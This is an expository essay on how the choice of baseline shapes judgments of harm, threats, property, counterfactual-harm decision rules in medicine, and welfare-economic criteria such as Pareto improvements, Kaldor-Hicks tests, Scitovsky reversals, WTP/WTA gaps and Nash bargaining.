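Bradley goes further and recommends, in a passage that Immerman quotes, that moral theory avoid the notion of harm altogether. People could still say that the choking left Phil worse off than peace would have and better off than dismemberment would have. Carlson reports that Norcross thinks someone who judges acts by their outcomes needs only comparisons like these. Avoiding the notion would be a greater loss for rules that give harm a special status, such as John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to do as they like if they don't harm others. Anyone who keeps such a rule still needs a baseline to determine what counts as harm.

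### Can the baseline itself be moral?

A baseline can also be what someone *ought* to have done. Immerman considers the view that a person harms someone by leaving them worse off than if the person had done the moral minimum, which means meeting all their obligations and doing nothing beyond them. On this view, neglecting the dog is a harm because its owner ought to care for it, but Batman doesn't harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs, since he has no duty to give them to him. A comparison with doing nothing can't distinguish these cases.

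Immerman rejects the view because people sometimes have a duty to cause harm. If a dog is about to attack a toddler and only a thrown rock will stop it, the parent ought to throw the rock. Throwing it is the moral minimum, so the view implies that doing so doesn't harm the dog, although it plainly does. The view may also be circular. If an act is harmful because it breaches a duty, the harm can't also explain why the agent had that duty.

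Robert Nozick faced a similar choice in his 1969 essay "Coercion". He proposed that a proposal is a threat if carrying it out would leave the recipient worse off than in the normal or expected course of events, and an offer if it would leave them better off. But "expected" can mean either what people predict or what morality requires. In one example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day promises to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with the usual beating, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beating at all.

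The moral baseline seems right here, but it gives the wrong answer in another of Nozick's examples. A drug dealer tells a regular customer, an addict, that he will supply him today only if the addict beats somebody up. Morality doesn't require the dealer to supply drugs, but the proposal still seems like a threat, because it takes away a sale the addict was counting on. Nozick tentatively suggested taking as the baseline whichever course of events the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten, and the addict prefers the usual sale, so both proposals count as threats.

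Under a moral baseline, mistreatment does not become acceptable just because it is routine. The drawback is that people have to agree on what morality requires before they can identify a threat. If workers call an employer's terms a threat because the employer owes them better ones, they can't then use the threat to prove what the employer owes them.

G. A. Cohen found this kind of circle in Nozick's treatment of freedom. For Nozick, other people's actions make a choice involuntary only if they had no right to act as they did. So owners who keep others off their land don't force anyone to do anything if they have a right to the land, and an appeal to freedom can't then establish that right.

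Nozick's theory of property uses a different baseline. In his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he allows people to take unowned things as property as long as nobody ends up worse off than if the things had stayed open to everyone. This condition, known as his *proviso*, prevents someone from taking the only water hole in a desert and charging whatever he likes.

Cohen objects in his 1995 book *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* that the proviso compares private ownership only with the unowned state. He imagines two people, A and B, who live off common land until A takes all of it and hires B to work there. Suppose that better organisation raises the harvest from 20 units to 30, and that the possible shares are:

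| Arrangement | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| The land stays open to both | 10 | 10 |
| A takes the land and hires B | 19 | 11 |
| B takes the land and hires A | 11 | 19 |
| A and B own and run the land together | 15 | 15 |

A's taking the land satisfies the proviso, because B gets 11 units instead of 10. But B gets 8 fewer than if B had taken the land, and 4 fewer than under joint ownership. A benefits from the proviso only because A acted first. Cohen adds that B now has to work under A's orders, which B may resent even with more to eat.

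Comparing each person's share with the best they could have had would not solve the problem, because A and B can't both have 19 units. The choice of baseline depends on who had a claim to the land at the start. Nozick assumes the land belonged to nobody, so A can take it without asking. If it belonged to both A and B, A would need B's consent, and B could refuse to accept less than 15 units.

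## Can "do no harm relative to a default" be a consistent decision rule?

A doctor who wants to avoid harm has to know how much harm to expect from each drug and how to weigh it against the drug's benefits, not just whether harm occurred in a single case. Two papers from 2022 turned philosophers' definitions of harm into formulas that an algorithm could use. Later work has examined whether choices made with such formulas are consistent with one another.

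### Harm measured against a default action

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but everyone who dies on the first would have died without it, while the second kills some people who would have recovered untreated. The paper reports that doctors systematically prefer the first, which survival rates alone can't explain.

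The definition compares each patient's outcome with the outcome that the same patient would have had under a *default action*:

$$h=\mathbb{E}\left[\max\bigl(0,\;U_{\text{default}}-U_{\text{actual}}\bigr)\right]$$

Here $U$ is the patient's utility, a number for how good the outcome is. Expected benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped. If survival is worth 1, death is worth 0 and the default is no treatment, the two treatments compare as follows:

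| Treatment | Survival rate | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Second | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The harm of 0.1 comes from patients who would have survived untreated but are fatally allergic to the second treatment. Half of all patients would have survived untreated, and a fifth of those are allergic. Benefit minus harm always equals the gain in average utility over the default, which is 0.3 for both treatments, so an agent that maximises average utility is indifferent between them. To make it prefer the first, Richens and his co-authors subtract harm from utility with a weight $\lambda$, giving $U-\lambda h$. This resembles an impact penalty that counts only losses, except that these are losses to a person.

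A penalty for harm differs from a penalty for risk. Suppose Alice has an investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return $80 to her. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which also multiplies any loss by 20. One that penalises variance never makes the $10 trade, because the trade doesn't reduce the variance. It prefers to shrink or cancel the investment. An assistant that penalises harm, with leaving the investment alone as the default, makes the trade once the weight on harm, $\lambda$, is above about 12.

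Richens and colleagues also prove that an objective based only on what actually happens can't reliably avoid needless harm. Under mild conditions, there is always a possible change in the environment that would make the objective favour an action that does more harm than another without doing more good.

Their drug-dose study used a model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials, with a dose of zero as the default. Symptoms improved most on average at 19.3 mg a day. With $\lambda$ at 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the range, small gains in effectiveness came with large increases in harm, so a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the effect. These figures are estimates from a model that assumes a patient's random variation is the same at every dose. The trials can't confirm this assumption because they don't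 show how the same patient would have done on a different dose.

### Harm as falling below a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a *default utility* instead, a level of well-being that serves as the standard. On their definition, an act harms someone if:

- the person's outcome is worse than the default utility; and
- the act, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

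An act *strictly* harms someone if, in addition, the alternative would not have turned out even worse.

In one of their examples, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead. It will hit that car in 8 seconds, and its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over. The self-driving car steers into a safety fence, which injures Bob less badly than the crash would have. If the default is that Bob is unhurt, the car harmed him but did not strictly harm him. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered clear. If alerting him was an option and he is right about his driving, the harm was strict. The definition identifies what the two sides disagree about but doesn't settle the dispute.

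Under the second condition, a surgeon whose operation can offer only temporary relief does not count as harming the patient. The patient remains below the default of good health, but the surgeon did not cause a worse outcome than another available action would have.

Whether an action counts as harm then depends on the default. In the United States, a customer who doesn't tip harms the waiter, because waiters there rely on tips for income. Where nobody expects a tip, the same decision does no harm. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for setting the default. They regard this flexibility as an advantage because it lets people who disagree about euthanasia, for example, trace their disagreement to the default.

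Richens and his co-authors also leave the choice of default to the user. Suppose a patient dies untreated. For a passing stranger who failed to help, they set the default to no treatment and find no harm. For a doctor who failed to give the treatment that clinical guidelines require, they set the default to that treatment and find harm. The formula is the same in both cases, but the user must judge what each person owed the patient. Both papers handle omission, the case of the golf clubs, this way.

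Beckers and colleagues object that comparing an act with a default action can miss harm. A doctor might follow the guidelines and prescribe a drug that sets off a rare and severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the formula compares the act with itself and finds no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is a point of comparison, not a standard of good conduct, and that the right comparison here is no treatment. That comparison gives the intuitive verdict that the drug harmed the patient, but the user has to recognise the harm before choosing that default.

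### Three treatments for tuberculosis

With more than two options, a rule against harm can also go in circles. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show this with a hypothetical case of latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease. They rank six outcomes from worst to best:

1. death within a year
2. extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis
3. multidrug-resistant tuberculosis
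4. latent tuberculosis
5. a cure with side effects
6. a cure without side effects

| Treatment | Worse result | Better result | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Death (1/6) | Latent tuberculosis (5/6) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | Extensively resistant (1/2) | Cure with side effects (1/2) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | Multidrug-resistant (5/6) | Cure without side effects (1/6) | 3.5 |

Their rule accepts a new treatment if at least as many patients would do better on it as would do worse. Trials don't reveal the exact number, but they do set limits on it. A patient gains from strong antibiotics if she would have died untreated or if the antibiotics cure her. These groups make up 1/6 and 1/2 of patients. If they don't overlap, 2/3 of patients gain. If the antibiotics cure everyone who would have died, only 1/2 gain. Similar reasoning gives limits for the other pairs:

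| Change | Share who do better | Share who do worse |
|---|---|---|
| From none to strong | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| From strong to weak | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| From weak to none | 2/3 to 5/6 | 1/6 to 1/3 |

So giving strong antibiotics is at least as good as not treating, and giving weak antibiotics is at least as good as giving strong ones, yet not treating is better than giving weak ones.

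More information would not necessarily break the cycle. Suppose doctors somehow knew how every patient would respond to all three options, and the population looked like this:

| Share of patients | Rank with no treatment | Rank on strong antibiotics | Rank on weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1/6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each change in the cycle then helps exactly two patients in three. (The paper's appendix has a 6 in place of the last 3 in the third row, which contradicts its own totals.)

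Suppose a clinic makes each accepted treatment the baseline for the next comparison. The rule then allows it to go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment. If nobody compares weak antibiotics with no treatment, the clinic stops at weak antibiotics, and most patients do worse than they would have untreated. If the baseline were always no treatment, weak antibiotics would fail the comparison and the clinic would not adopt them.

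### Counting patients and measuring harm

The cycle arises because the rule counts how many patients gain or lose and ignores by how much. Surviving with resistant tuberculosis instead of dying counts for no more than avoiding nausea during a cure. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average utilities instead, which can't produce a cycle because each treatment has a single score. But someone then has to decide how much better one outcome is than another. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics rank first and no treatment ranks last. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order reverses.

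The harm-penalised utility of Richens and colleagues also depends on the size of gains and losses, and it can't produce a cycle either. It allows a change from the default only if the gain in average utility exceeds $\lambda$ times the expected harm. Every allowed change therefore raises average utility, so no series of them can return to its starting point, even if the default moves each time. The tuberculosis case is an objection to rules that count winners and losers, but it doesn't apply to every rule that gives harm extra weight.

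The penalty has a different weakness. On the scale from 1 to 6, all three treatments average 3.5, so no change brings an average gain, and every change harms somebody. With any positive $\lambda$, a clinic therefore keeps whichever of the three it already uses, so its starting point decides whether it ever gives antibiotics.

Giving extra weight to harm has a similar effect on the counting rule. If each patient who does worse counts more than five times as much as each patient who does better, none of the three treatments can replace another. This removes the cycle, but whichever treatment is the default stays in place.

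### Russian roulette

A default can even block a change that plainly saves lives. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, imagine a player whose present gun kills with probability 1/6 and who may switch to one that kills with probability 1/7. The rule gives half a point if switching saves the player's life and takes away a whole point if switching kills him. If the two guns are independent, the probabilities are:

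- switching saves him: 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42
- switching kills him: 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42

The expected score is 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so under the rule he should keep the more dangerous gun. This score is half the harm-penalised utility with $\lambda=1$. Under the same assumptions, the rule favours switching only to a gun with less than a 1/11 chance of killing him.

Gelman and Mikhaeil trace the mistake to assuming that whether the player would survive each gun is already determined. They propose calculating the chance of survival with each gun first, then applying the extra weight on losses. Switching raises that chance from 5/6 to 6/7, which gives it a score of 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84, so the player should switch.

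They contrast this with a snakebite that is fatal without treatment. The present antidote fails in the 1/6 of people with one genetic condition, and a new antidote fails in the 1/7 with an unrelated condition. The arithmetic is the same as in the first calculation, but here the switch would kill particular people whom the old antidote would have saved. Someone who gives special weight to not causing deaths therefore has a reason to refuse the switch.

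The line between the two cases isn't always clear. Suppose a company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and can arrange to lose those with numbers divisible by 7 instead. Each customer's fate is fixed in advance, as with the snakebite, but the two groups don't differ in any relevant way. Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest that it could make sense to treat this as chance, and that the right model depends on why someone wanted to give losses extra weight.

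### Is the preference incoherent?

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend preferences of this kind. They first apply the roulette probabilities to a judge who can release people before trial or require cash bail. If released, 5/6 of people would avoid rearrest, and with bail 6/7 would. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest in 6/42 of cases and causes one in 5/42. A judge who thinks the state should be especially reluctant to cause harm by coercion might reasonably choose release, even though bail gives the lower rearrest rate.

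Koch and colleagues' main argument concerns the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for consistent choice under uncertainty. One is *transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A person's preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when the person maximises the expected value of some utility function, a result known as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Economists usually apply the axioms to outcomes that actually occur. Koch and colleagues apply them to fuller descriptions that include the decision and what would have happened under every available option. The theorem still holds for these descriptions, so a preference against causing harm can satisfy all the axioms.

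On this description, "strong antibiotics when the alternative was no treatment" and "strong antibiotics when the alternative was weak ones" are different options, so the three tuberculosis choices don't form a loop. A loop appears only if we drop the alternatives from the description and rank the treatments by their own results, using a separate choice for each pair. Koch and colleagues call this a *menu-dependent projection*.

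They contrast it with a *context-dependent projection*, which scores each option once against the full list and so can't produce a cycle. For example, a treatment could earn a point for every other treatment that it beats for a given patient. In the population described above, each treatment beats one rival for 2/3 of patients and the other for 1/3, so all three average one point and tie. But if weak antibiotics did not exist, strong antibiotics would beat no treatment by 2/3 to 1/3. The ranking of two treatments therefore depends on whether a third is on the list.

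Koch and colleagues also reject Gelman and Mikhaeil's repair. Two formulas can agree whenever survival is certain or impossible but differ for the probabilities in between. One favours the safer gun, and another gives −1/21 again, so the repair doesn't determine an answer until one chooses a formula. With two options, under mild conditions, the repaired rule also recommends the same choice as some ordinary utility. In the roulette case it picks the option with the higher chance of survival, and the special concern about causing harm has no effect.

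The reply answers the objection that giving harm extra weight is inherently contradictory. It helps the clinic less, because the clinic has to act on the treatments and not on their full descriptions. If the clinic makes one comparison at a time and adopts each winner, it still cycles through the treatments. To avoid this, it has to compare all the treatments together, keep one default fixed, or use a rule that measures the size of gains and losses.

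The axioms also don't determine what the default should be. In the bail example, release is the default and bail is the change. If bail were the default, release would prevent a rearrest in 5/42 of cases and cause one in 6/42, for a score of 0.5 × 5/42 − 6/42 = −1/12, so the judge would keep bail. Both rankings satisfy the axioms, yet the same numbers support opposite decisions. The judge's reluctance to coerce people is a good reason to make release the default, but it is a view about liberty that the formula can't supply. Koch and colleagues accept this. They argue that decision-makers should choose the utility function and that statisticians should then find the best decision under it.

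### What trials can and can't measure

Whatever the default, applying these rules requires knowing how the same patient would fare under different options, and a patient in an ordinary trial receives only one. In the example from Richens and colleagues, a trial of either treatment would show that 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients survived. Yet the first treatment harms nobody, while the second kills 10% of all patients, who would have lived without it. From those two survival rates alone, the share harmed could be anything from 0 to 20%.

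Researchers can narrow the range by assuming that patients who do well on one treatment also tend to do well on the other. This is often plausible, but trials can't test it. Information about patients, such as age or medical history, may also help, but it won't necessarily give an exact figure. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows a related limit for AI systems, which is that observers can't infer from a system's behaviour alone how harmful it believes its decisions are.

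One class of utilities avoids the problem. Koch and colleagues draw on an earlier proof by Koch and Imai that trials can determine the expected utility of a decision in every population only if the utility is *additive*:

$$\tilde u(d;y_0,\dots,y_{K-1})=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}u_k(d;y_k)$$

Here $d$ is the option chosen, $K$ is the number of options and $y_k$ is the outcome the patient would have under option $k$. Each term involves the outcome under only one option, so its average depends only on how patients do under that option, which a trial can measure. Harm doesn't have this form, because it depends on whether the same patient would have lived under one option *and* died under another.

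With two options, an additive utility always ranks them the same way as some ordinary utility that ignores what might have happened. With three or more, it can express preferences that an ordinary utility can't, such as a greater reluctance to choose one treatment when a rejected treatment has good results on average. But it still can't account for the harm that makes doctors prefer the first of Richens and colleagues' two treatments. The two treatments have identical trial results, so an additive utility can favour the first only if the designer adds a bonus for that specific treatment.

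## What does welfare economics say about gains measured from the status quo?

Most public policies make some people better off and others worse off, so judging them seems to require weighing one person's gain against another's loss. In the 1930s many economists came to believe such comparisons had no scientific basis, as Sen (1999) recounts in his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*. From the 1940s they relied instead on the *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

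This definition uses the situation before the change as its baseline. Suppose Ana and Ben fish the same lake, and either of two reforms would raise their combined catch from 10 tonnes a year to 12. One would give Ana 9 tonnes and Ben 3, and the other would give them 6 each.

| Present catch (Ana, Ben) | Reform to (9, 3) | Reform to (6, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 2) | Pareto improvement | Ana loses 2 |
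| (5, 5) | Ben loses 2 | Pareto improvement |

Even if they could divide the 12 tonnes any way they liked, a Pareto improvement would have to leave Ana with 8 to 10 tonnes in the first case and 5 to 7 in the second, so no division is a Pareto improvement from both starting points.

### Giving everyone a veto

A rule that allows only Pareto improvements lets anyone who would lose from a change block it. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed something close to this for public spending in an 1896 essay, published in English as *A New Principle of Just Taxation* (1958). Parliament would vote on each item of spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and each package would need unanimous or nearly unanimous support (Filoso 2026, *The Impossible Unanimity*). Wicksell called it "a blatant injustice" to make people pay for something that doesn't further their interests (quoted in DBx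 2017, *Quotation of the Day*). But full unanimity would let a single member block what nearly everyone wanted, or demand concessions for agreeing, so he settled for large majorities such as three quarters or seven eighths.

The American economist James Buchanan, who translated part of the essay, built a theory of constitutions on the same idea. He and Gordon Tullock argued in *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, that agreement is the test of whether a change benefits everyone. Suppose smoke from a factory damages nearby homes. If the damage exceeds the cost of a filter, some arrangement will suit both sides, such as taxing the homeowners to compensate the factory for fitting one. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that if no arrangement would win everyone's agreement, even when negotiating costs nothing, the harm was only apparent.

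In practice, negotiation takes a lot of time and effort, especially in large groups. *The Calculus of Consent* therefore predicts that people will agree unanimously on a constitution that lets smaller majorities make ordinary decisions.

Buchanan denied that any of this was praise for the status quo. In *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo* (1975), he wrote, "We start from here." He meant that the existing rules are the only ones in force, so any change has to begin from them, even if people would prefer others.

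### Objections to the veto

Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, describe two common criticisms of giving people a veto over change. One is that a veto treats the options unequally. If a reform needs the support of two thirds of five voters, it fails with three in favour, whereas the status quo survives with only two. The other is that a veto treats people unequally, because it gives extra power to those who happen to like things as they are.

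Munger and Vanberg reply that critics then need another standard for judging which arrangements are legitimate, and that Buchanan doubted anyone could supply one that didn't depend on agreement. That is a reasonable challenge, but it doesn't make the present arrangement fair, because the veto protects Ana's 8 tonnes just as firmly if she got them last year by fencing off the best bay.

Sen objects that the Pareto criterion takes no account of distribution. Moving a tonne from Ana to Ben is never a Pareto improvement, however rich she is and however hungry he is. According to Filoso, Wicksell thought that consent could make taxes just only if the distribution of wealth was already just, and he looked to inheritance taxes and land reform to make it so. But the rich would lose from those measures and could veto them, so his rule can't produce the just distribution it depends on.

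Filoso argues that Wicksell's successors each gave up one of his two requirements, consent and a just starting point. The economist Richard Musgrave assigned redistribution to a separate, compulsory part of the budget, while Buchanan kept consent and dropped the just starting point. Sixteen American states now require more than a simple majority to raise taxes, also without requiring that the starting point be just.

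### Compensation that nobody has to pay

Few reforms leave nobody worse off, so the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed weaker tests around 1940. Lozada, an economist at the University of Utah, states them in roughly this form:

- **Kaldor's test:** adopt a policy if people could then redistribute its results so that nobody would be worse off than before and someone would be better off.
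- **Hicks's test:** reject a policy if people could redistribute what they have without it so that nobody would be worse off than under the policy and someone would be better off.

Kaldor's baseline is how well off people are before the policy, and Hicks's is how well off they would be under it.

Suppose a dam earns farmers $100 million and costs fishers $60 million. The farmers could pay the fishers $80 million and both groups would gain, so the dam passes Kaldor's test. But as Feldman points out in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, these payments are only theoretical, so the dam passes even if the fishers get nothing. Munger and Vanberg report that Buchanan insisted on actual payment. He thought that outsiders could only guess how much compensation people needed, and that the way to find out was to get their agreement.

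### Scitovsky's reversal

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky found that a change can pass Kaldor's test and, once people have made it, going back can pass the test too. In an example with two people and two goods, Ana gives each fish a score of 3 and each loaf 1, while Ben gives each fish 1 and each loaf 3. The scores show which bundles each person prefers, and the example doesn't require comparing Ana's scores with Ben's.

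| State | Goods available | Ana gets | Ben gets | Scores (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 fish, 2 loaves | 2 fish | 4 fish, 2 loaves | (6, 10) |
| B | 2 fish, 6 loaves | 2 fish, 4 loaves | 2 loaves | (10, 6) |
| B, shared differently | 2 fish, 6 loaves | 2 fish, 1 loaf | 5 loaves | (7, 15) |
| A, shared differently | 6 fish, 2 loaves | 5 fish | 1 fish, 2 loaves | (15, 7) |

The move from A to B and the move from B back to A both pass Kaldor's test. B's goods could be shared to give Ana 7 and Ben 15, compared with the 6 and 10 they have in A. A's goods could be shared to give Ana 15 and Ben 7, compared with the 10 and 6 they have in B.

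The cause is a mismatch between the goods and the person who gets most of them. State A has plenty of fish, which Ana values more, but Ben gets most of the goods. State B has plenty of bread, which Ben values more, but Ana gets most of the goods. So in each state, the person who is doing well would be better suited by the other state's goods.

Scitovsky's remedy was a double test, which counts a change as an improvement only if the change passes Kaldor's test and the reverse change fails it. *Why the Kaldor-Hicks criterion can be non-transitive* states this condition formally. Neither A nor B is better than the other by the double test.

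Gorman (1955), in *The Intransitivity of Certain Criteria Used in Welfare Economics*, proved that even the double test can give inconsistent rankings. We can build a circular ranking by adding a third good, eggs, which Ana and Ben each give a score of 2.

| State | Goods available | Ana gets | Ben gets | Scores (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 fish, 5 eggs, 2 loaves | 1 fish | Everything else | (3, 17) |
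| D | 1 fish, 4 eggs, 4 loaves | 1 fish, 4 eggs | 4 loaves | (11, 12) |
| E | 4 fish, 4 loaves | 4 fish, 3 loaves | 1 loaf | (15, 3) |

- **D is better than C.** D's goods could give (5, 18), which beats (3, 17). C's goods could not give (11, 12), because those scores add up to 23 and no way of sharing C's goods gives a total above 22.
- **E is better than D.** E's goods could give (12, 12), which beats (11, 12). D's goods could not give (15, 3), because Ana would need all of them to reach 15.
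- **C is better than E.** C's goods could give (16, 6), which beats (15, 3). E's goods could not give (3, 17), because Ben would reach only 16 if he had all of them.

The blog post *Welfare economics* concludes from Scitovsky's argument that, when a policy changes what an economy produces, only an actual Pareto improvement is an objective gain. Just, Schmitz and Zerbe (2012), in *Scitovsky reversals and practical benefit-cost analysis*, think the worry about reversals is overblown, because they are unlikely in most practical applications. That seems right for a project like a new bypass, since few single projects redistribute as much as the change in the example, which swaps Ana's and Ben's positions. Their argument is weaker for reforms of land ownership or trade, which can redistribute that much.

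They also argued that, with fixed production possibilities, a reversal requires an inferior good, one that people buy less of as they get richer. They later published an erratum on this point, *Scitovsky reversals in benefit-cost analysis with normal goods*.

### One change, two prices

Economists often put a monetary value on a change, but that value also depends on the baseline. The *compensating variation* is the payment that would return a person to their original level of well-being after the change. The *equivalent variation* is the payment that, without the change, would bring them to the level of well-being the change would have produced.

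Suppose a lakeside resident has an income of 100, and their well-being is their income multiplied by the lake's quality index. A clean-up would raise the index from 60 to 75, and so raise well-being from 6,000 to 7,500. With the clean-up, an income of 80 would keep well-being at 6,000 (80 × 75). Without it, the resident would need an income of 125 to reach 7,500 (125 × 60).

| Change in the index | Compensating variation | Equivalent variation |
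|---|---|---|
| From 60 up to 75 | Resident pays 20 | Resident receives 25 |
| From 75 down to 60 | Resident receives 25 | Resident pays 20 |

If the clean-up costs 22 per resident, residents will not pay for it, because it is worth only 20 to them. But if the lake is already clean and letting it decline would save 22 per resident, they will not accept the decline, because they would want 25. The lake stays as it is in both cases.

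This is a problem for Buchanan and Tullock's test of the factory smoke. The homeowners may fail to buy out the factory even though the smoke harms them, and if they had started with a right to clean air, the factory might also have failed to buy their consent.

### How large is the gap?

In the lake example, the higher price is 1.25 times the lower one. Studies usually find a much higher ratio. Tunçel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, combined studies that measured both prices for the same good. On average, people wanted 3.28 times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. The ratio was 6.23 for environmental goods and smaller for ordinary private goods.

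Part of the gap may come from how researchers ask. Tunçel and Hammitt found a smaller gap when people had experience of valuing the good, in real markets or repeated trials, and when the method gave them a reason to answer honestly. The gap was also smaller in more recent studies, which changes in method only partly explain. An earlier meta-analysis, Önçüler and Sayman's (2005) *Effects of study design characteristics on the WTA-WTP disparity*, found that repeated bidding narrowed the gap, as did asking the same people for both prices. Requiring people to pay out of their own pockets widened it, compared with indirect payments such as tax reductions. The gap also appears when people trade for real, so hypothetical questions aren't its only cause.

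A popular psychological explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, by Chapman, Dean and colleagues, tested this with lotteries in four surveys of 4,000 American adults, using real incentives. It found the usual gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay, but little sign that the gap was related to loss aversion for risky prospects. The two prices were also, at best, weakly correlated, so people who would pay more for a lottery did not reliably demand more to give it up. An earlier survey, *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated* (2017), found a slightly negative correlation.

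This result counts against correcting for the gap with a fixed multiplier, which would work only if the two prices rose and fell together. But the result comes from lotteries and doesn't show what causes the larger gap for lakes and forests.

### Is attachment to the status quo a mistake?

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) discusses an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar and were then offered a swap. About 90% kept what they had, although the gifts had been assigned at random. Bostrom and Ord accept that keeping the gift may not be an error, since the students could have become attached to it.

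They find a study of Californian electricity customers harder to explain that way. Some customers had a much more reliable supply than others, and both groups chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of those with the reliable supply, 60.2% preferred to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3% preferred their existing service and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

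Bostrom and Ord's *reversal test* is a way to detect bias toward the status quo. If people think that increasing some quantity would have bad consequences overall, and think the same about decreasing it, they should explain why the present amount is better than both slightly more and slightly less. When a quantity can take many values, usually few of them are better than the values on either side, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of those few.

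Suppose Ana opposes both raising and lowering the lake's water level. She could pass the test by pointing out that everyone has built jetties to suit the present level. This is an appeal to transition costs, one of four replies that Bostrom and Ord consider. The second is that evolution has already adjusted the quantity, as it probably has with the size of the human heart relative to the body. The third is that the possible losses from a change outweigh the possible gains. The fourth is that we have no duty to create different people merely because their lives would be better. Bostrom and Ord argue that none of these defeats the case for safely increasing human intelligence, their main example.

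To answer the reply about transition costs, they add a *double reversal test*. Imagine that a poison in the water supply is about to cause mild brain damage, and that people take a gene therapy that permanently raises their intelligence just enough to offset it. Years later the poison disappears, so intelligence will rise above its old level unless somebody intervenes. Schools would have to rewrite their curricula, just as they would after an ordinary enhancement, but nobody would poison the water to avoid that work. If the rise is welcome in this case, its consequences can't be a good reason to reject an ordinary enhancement.

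The test has limits, some of which Bostrom and Ord point out. It is less decisive for large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a peak. It also concerns only consequences, so it doesn't refute Buchanan, who never held that the status quo was best. But it does reveal a problem with his veto. If people overvalue what they already have, a unanimity rule lets whoever overvalues it most block a change.

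### Dividing the gains from agreement

Even when everyone can gain, they may disagree about how to share the gains. The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution in 1950 that uses each side's *fallback*, what it gets if they fail to agree. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two sides' shares and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are their fallbacks, Nash's solution is the division that maximises the product of their gains:

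$$(x_1-d_1)(x_2-d_2)$$

Suppose Ana and Ben have 10 units to divide and care only about how many they get. If both fallbacks are 0, the product is largest when they get 5 each (5 × 5 = 25). If Ana can get 4 units without Ben's agreement and he can get nothing without hers, the best division is 7 for Ana and 3 for Ben:

| Division (Ana, Ben) | Product with fallback (0, 0) | Product with fallback (4, 0) |
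|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 25 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| (6, 4) | 24 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| (7, 3) | 21 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| (8, 2) | 16 | 4 × 2 = 8 |

Each side gets its fallback plus half of what remains, so Ana would also gain if Ben's fallback got worse. Adding the gains instead of multiplying them would not single out one division, because every division of the 10 units gives the same total.

An example of Buchanan's fits this formula, although he doesn't use it. Two people living in anarchy have 10 and 2 units left after fighting and defence. They agree to disarm, which leaves them with 15 and 7, a gain of 5 each. Years later, the stronger one suspects that a return to anarchy would now leave them with 6 each. He may then accept 13 and 9 to make the peace more secure. With 6 each as the fallback, Nash's solution would be 11 each.

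So those who benefit from the status quo may agree to give up some of their advantage, which partly answers the complaint that a veto blocks all change. But they agree because the other side has become stronger, and a group that stays weak can't expect the same concession.

### Moral theories as bargainers

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply the same solution to a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. They treat the theories as bargainers and choose the option $a$ with the largest

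$$\prod_i \bigl(u_i(a)-d_i\bigr)^{p_i}$$

where $u_i(a)$ is how good theory $i$ rates the option, $d_i$ is the theory's fallback and $p_i$ is the person's confidence in the theory. Doubling all of one theory's ratings, including its fallback, doesn't change which option wins. The method therefore needs no common scale for comparing, say, a rights violation in one theory with lost happiness in another.

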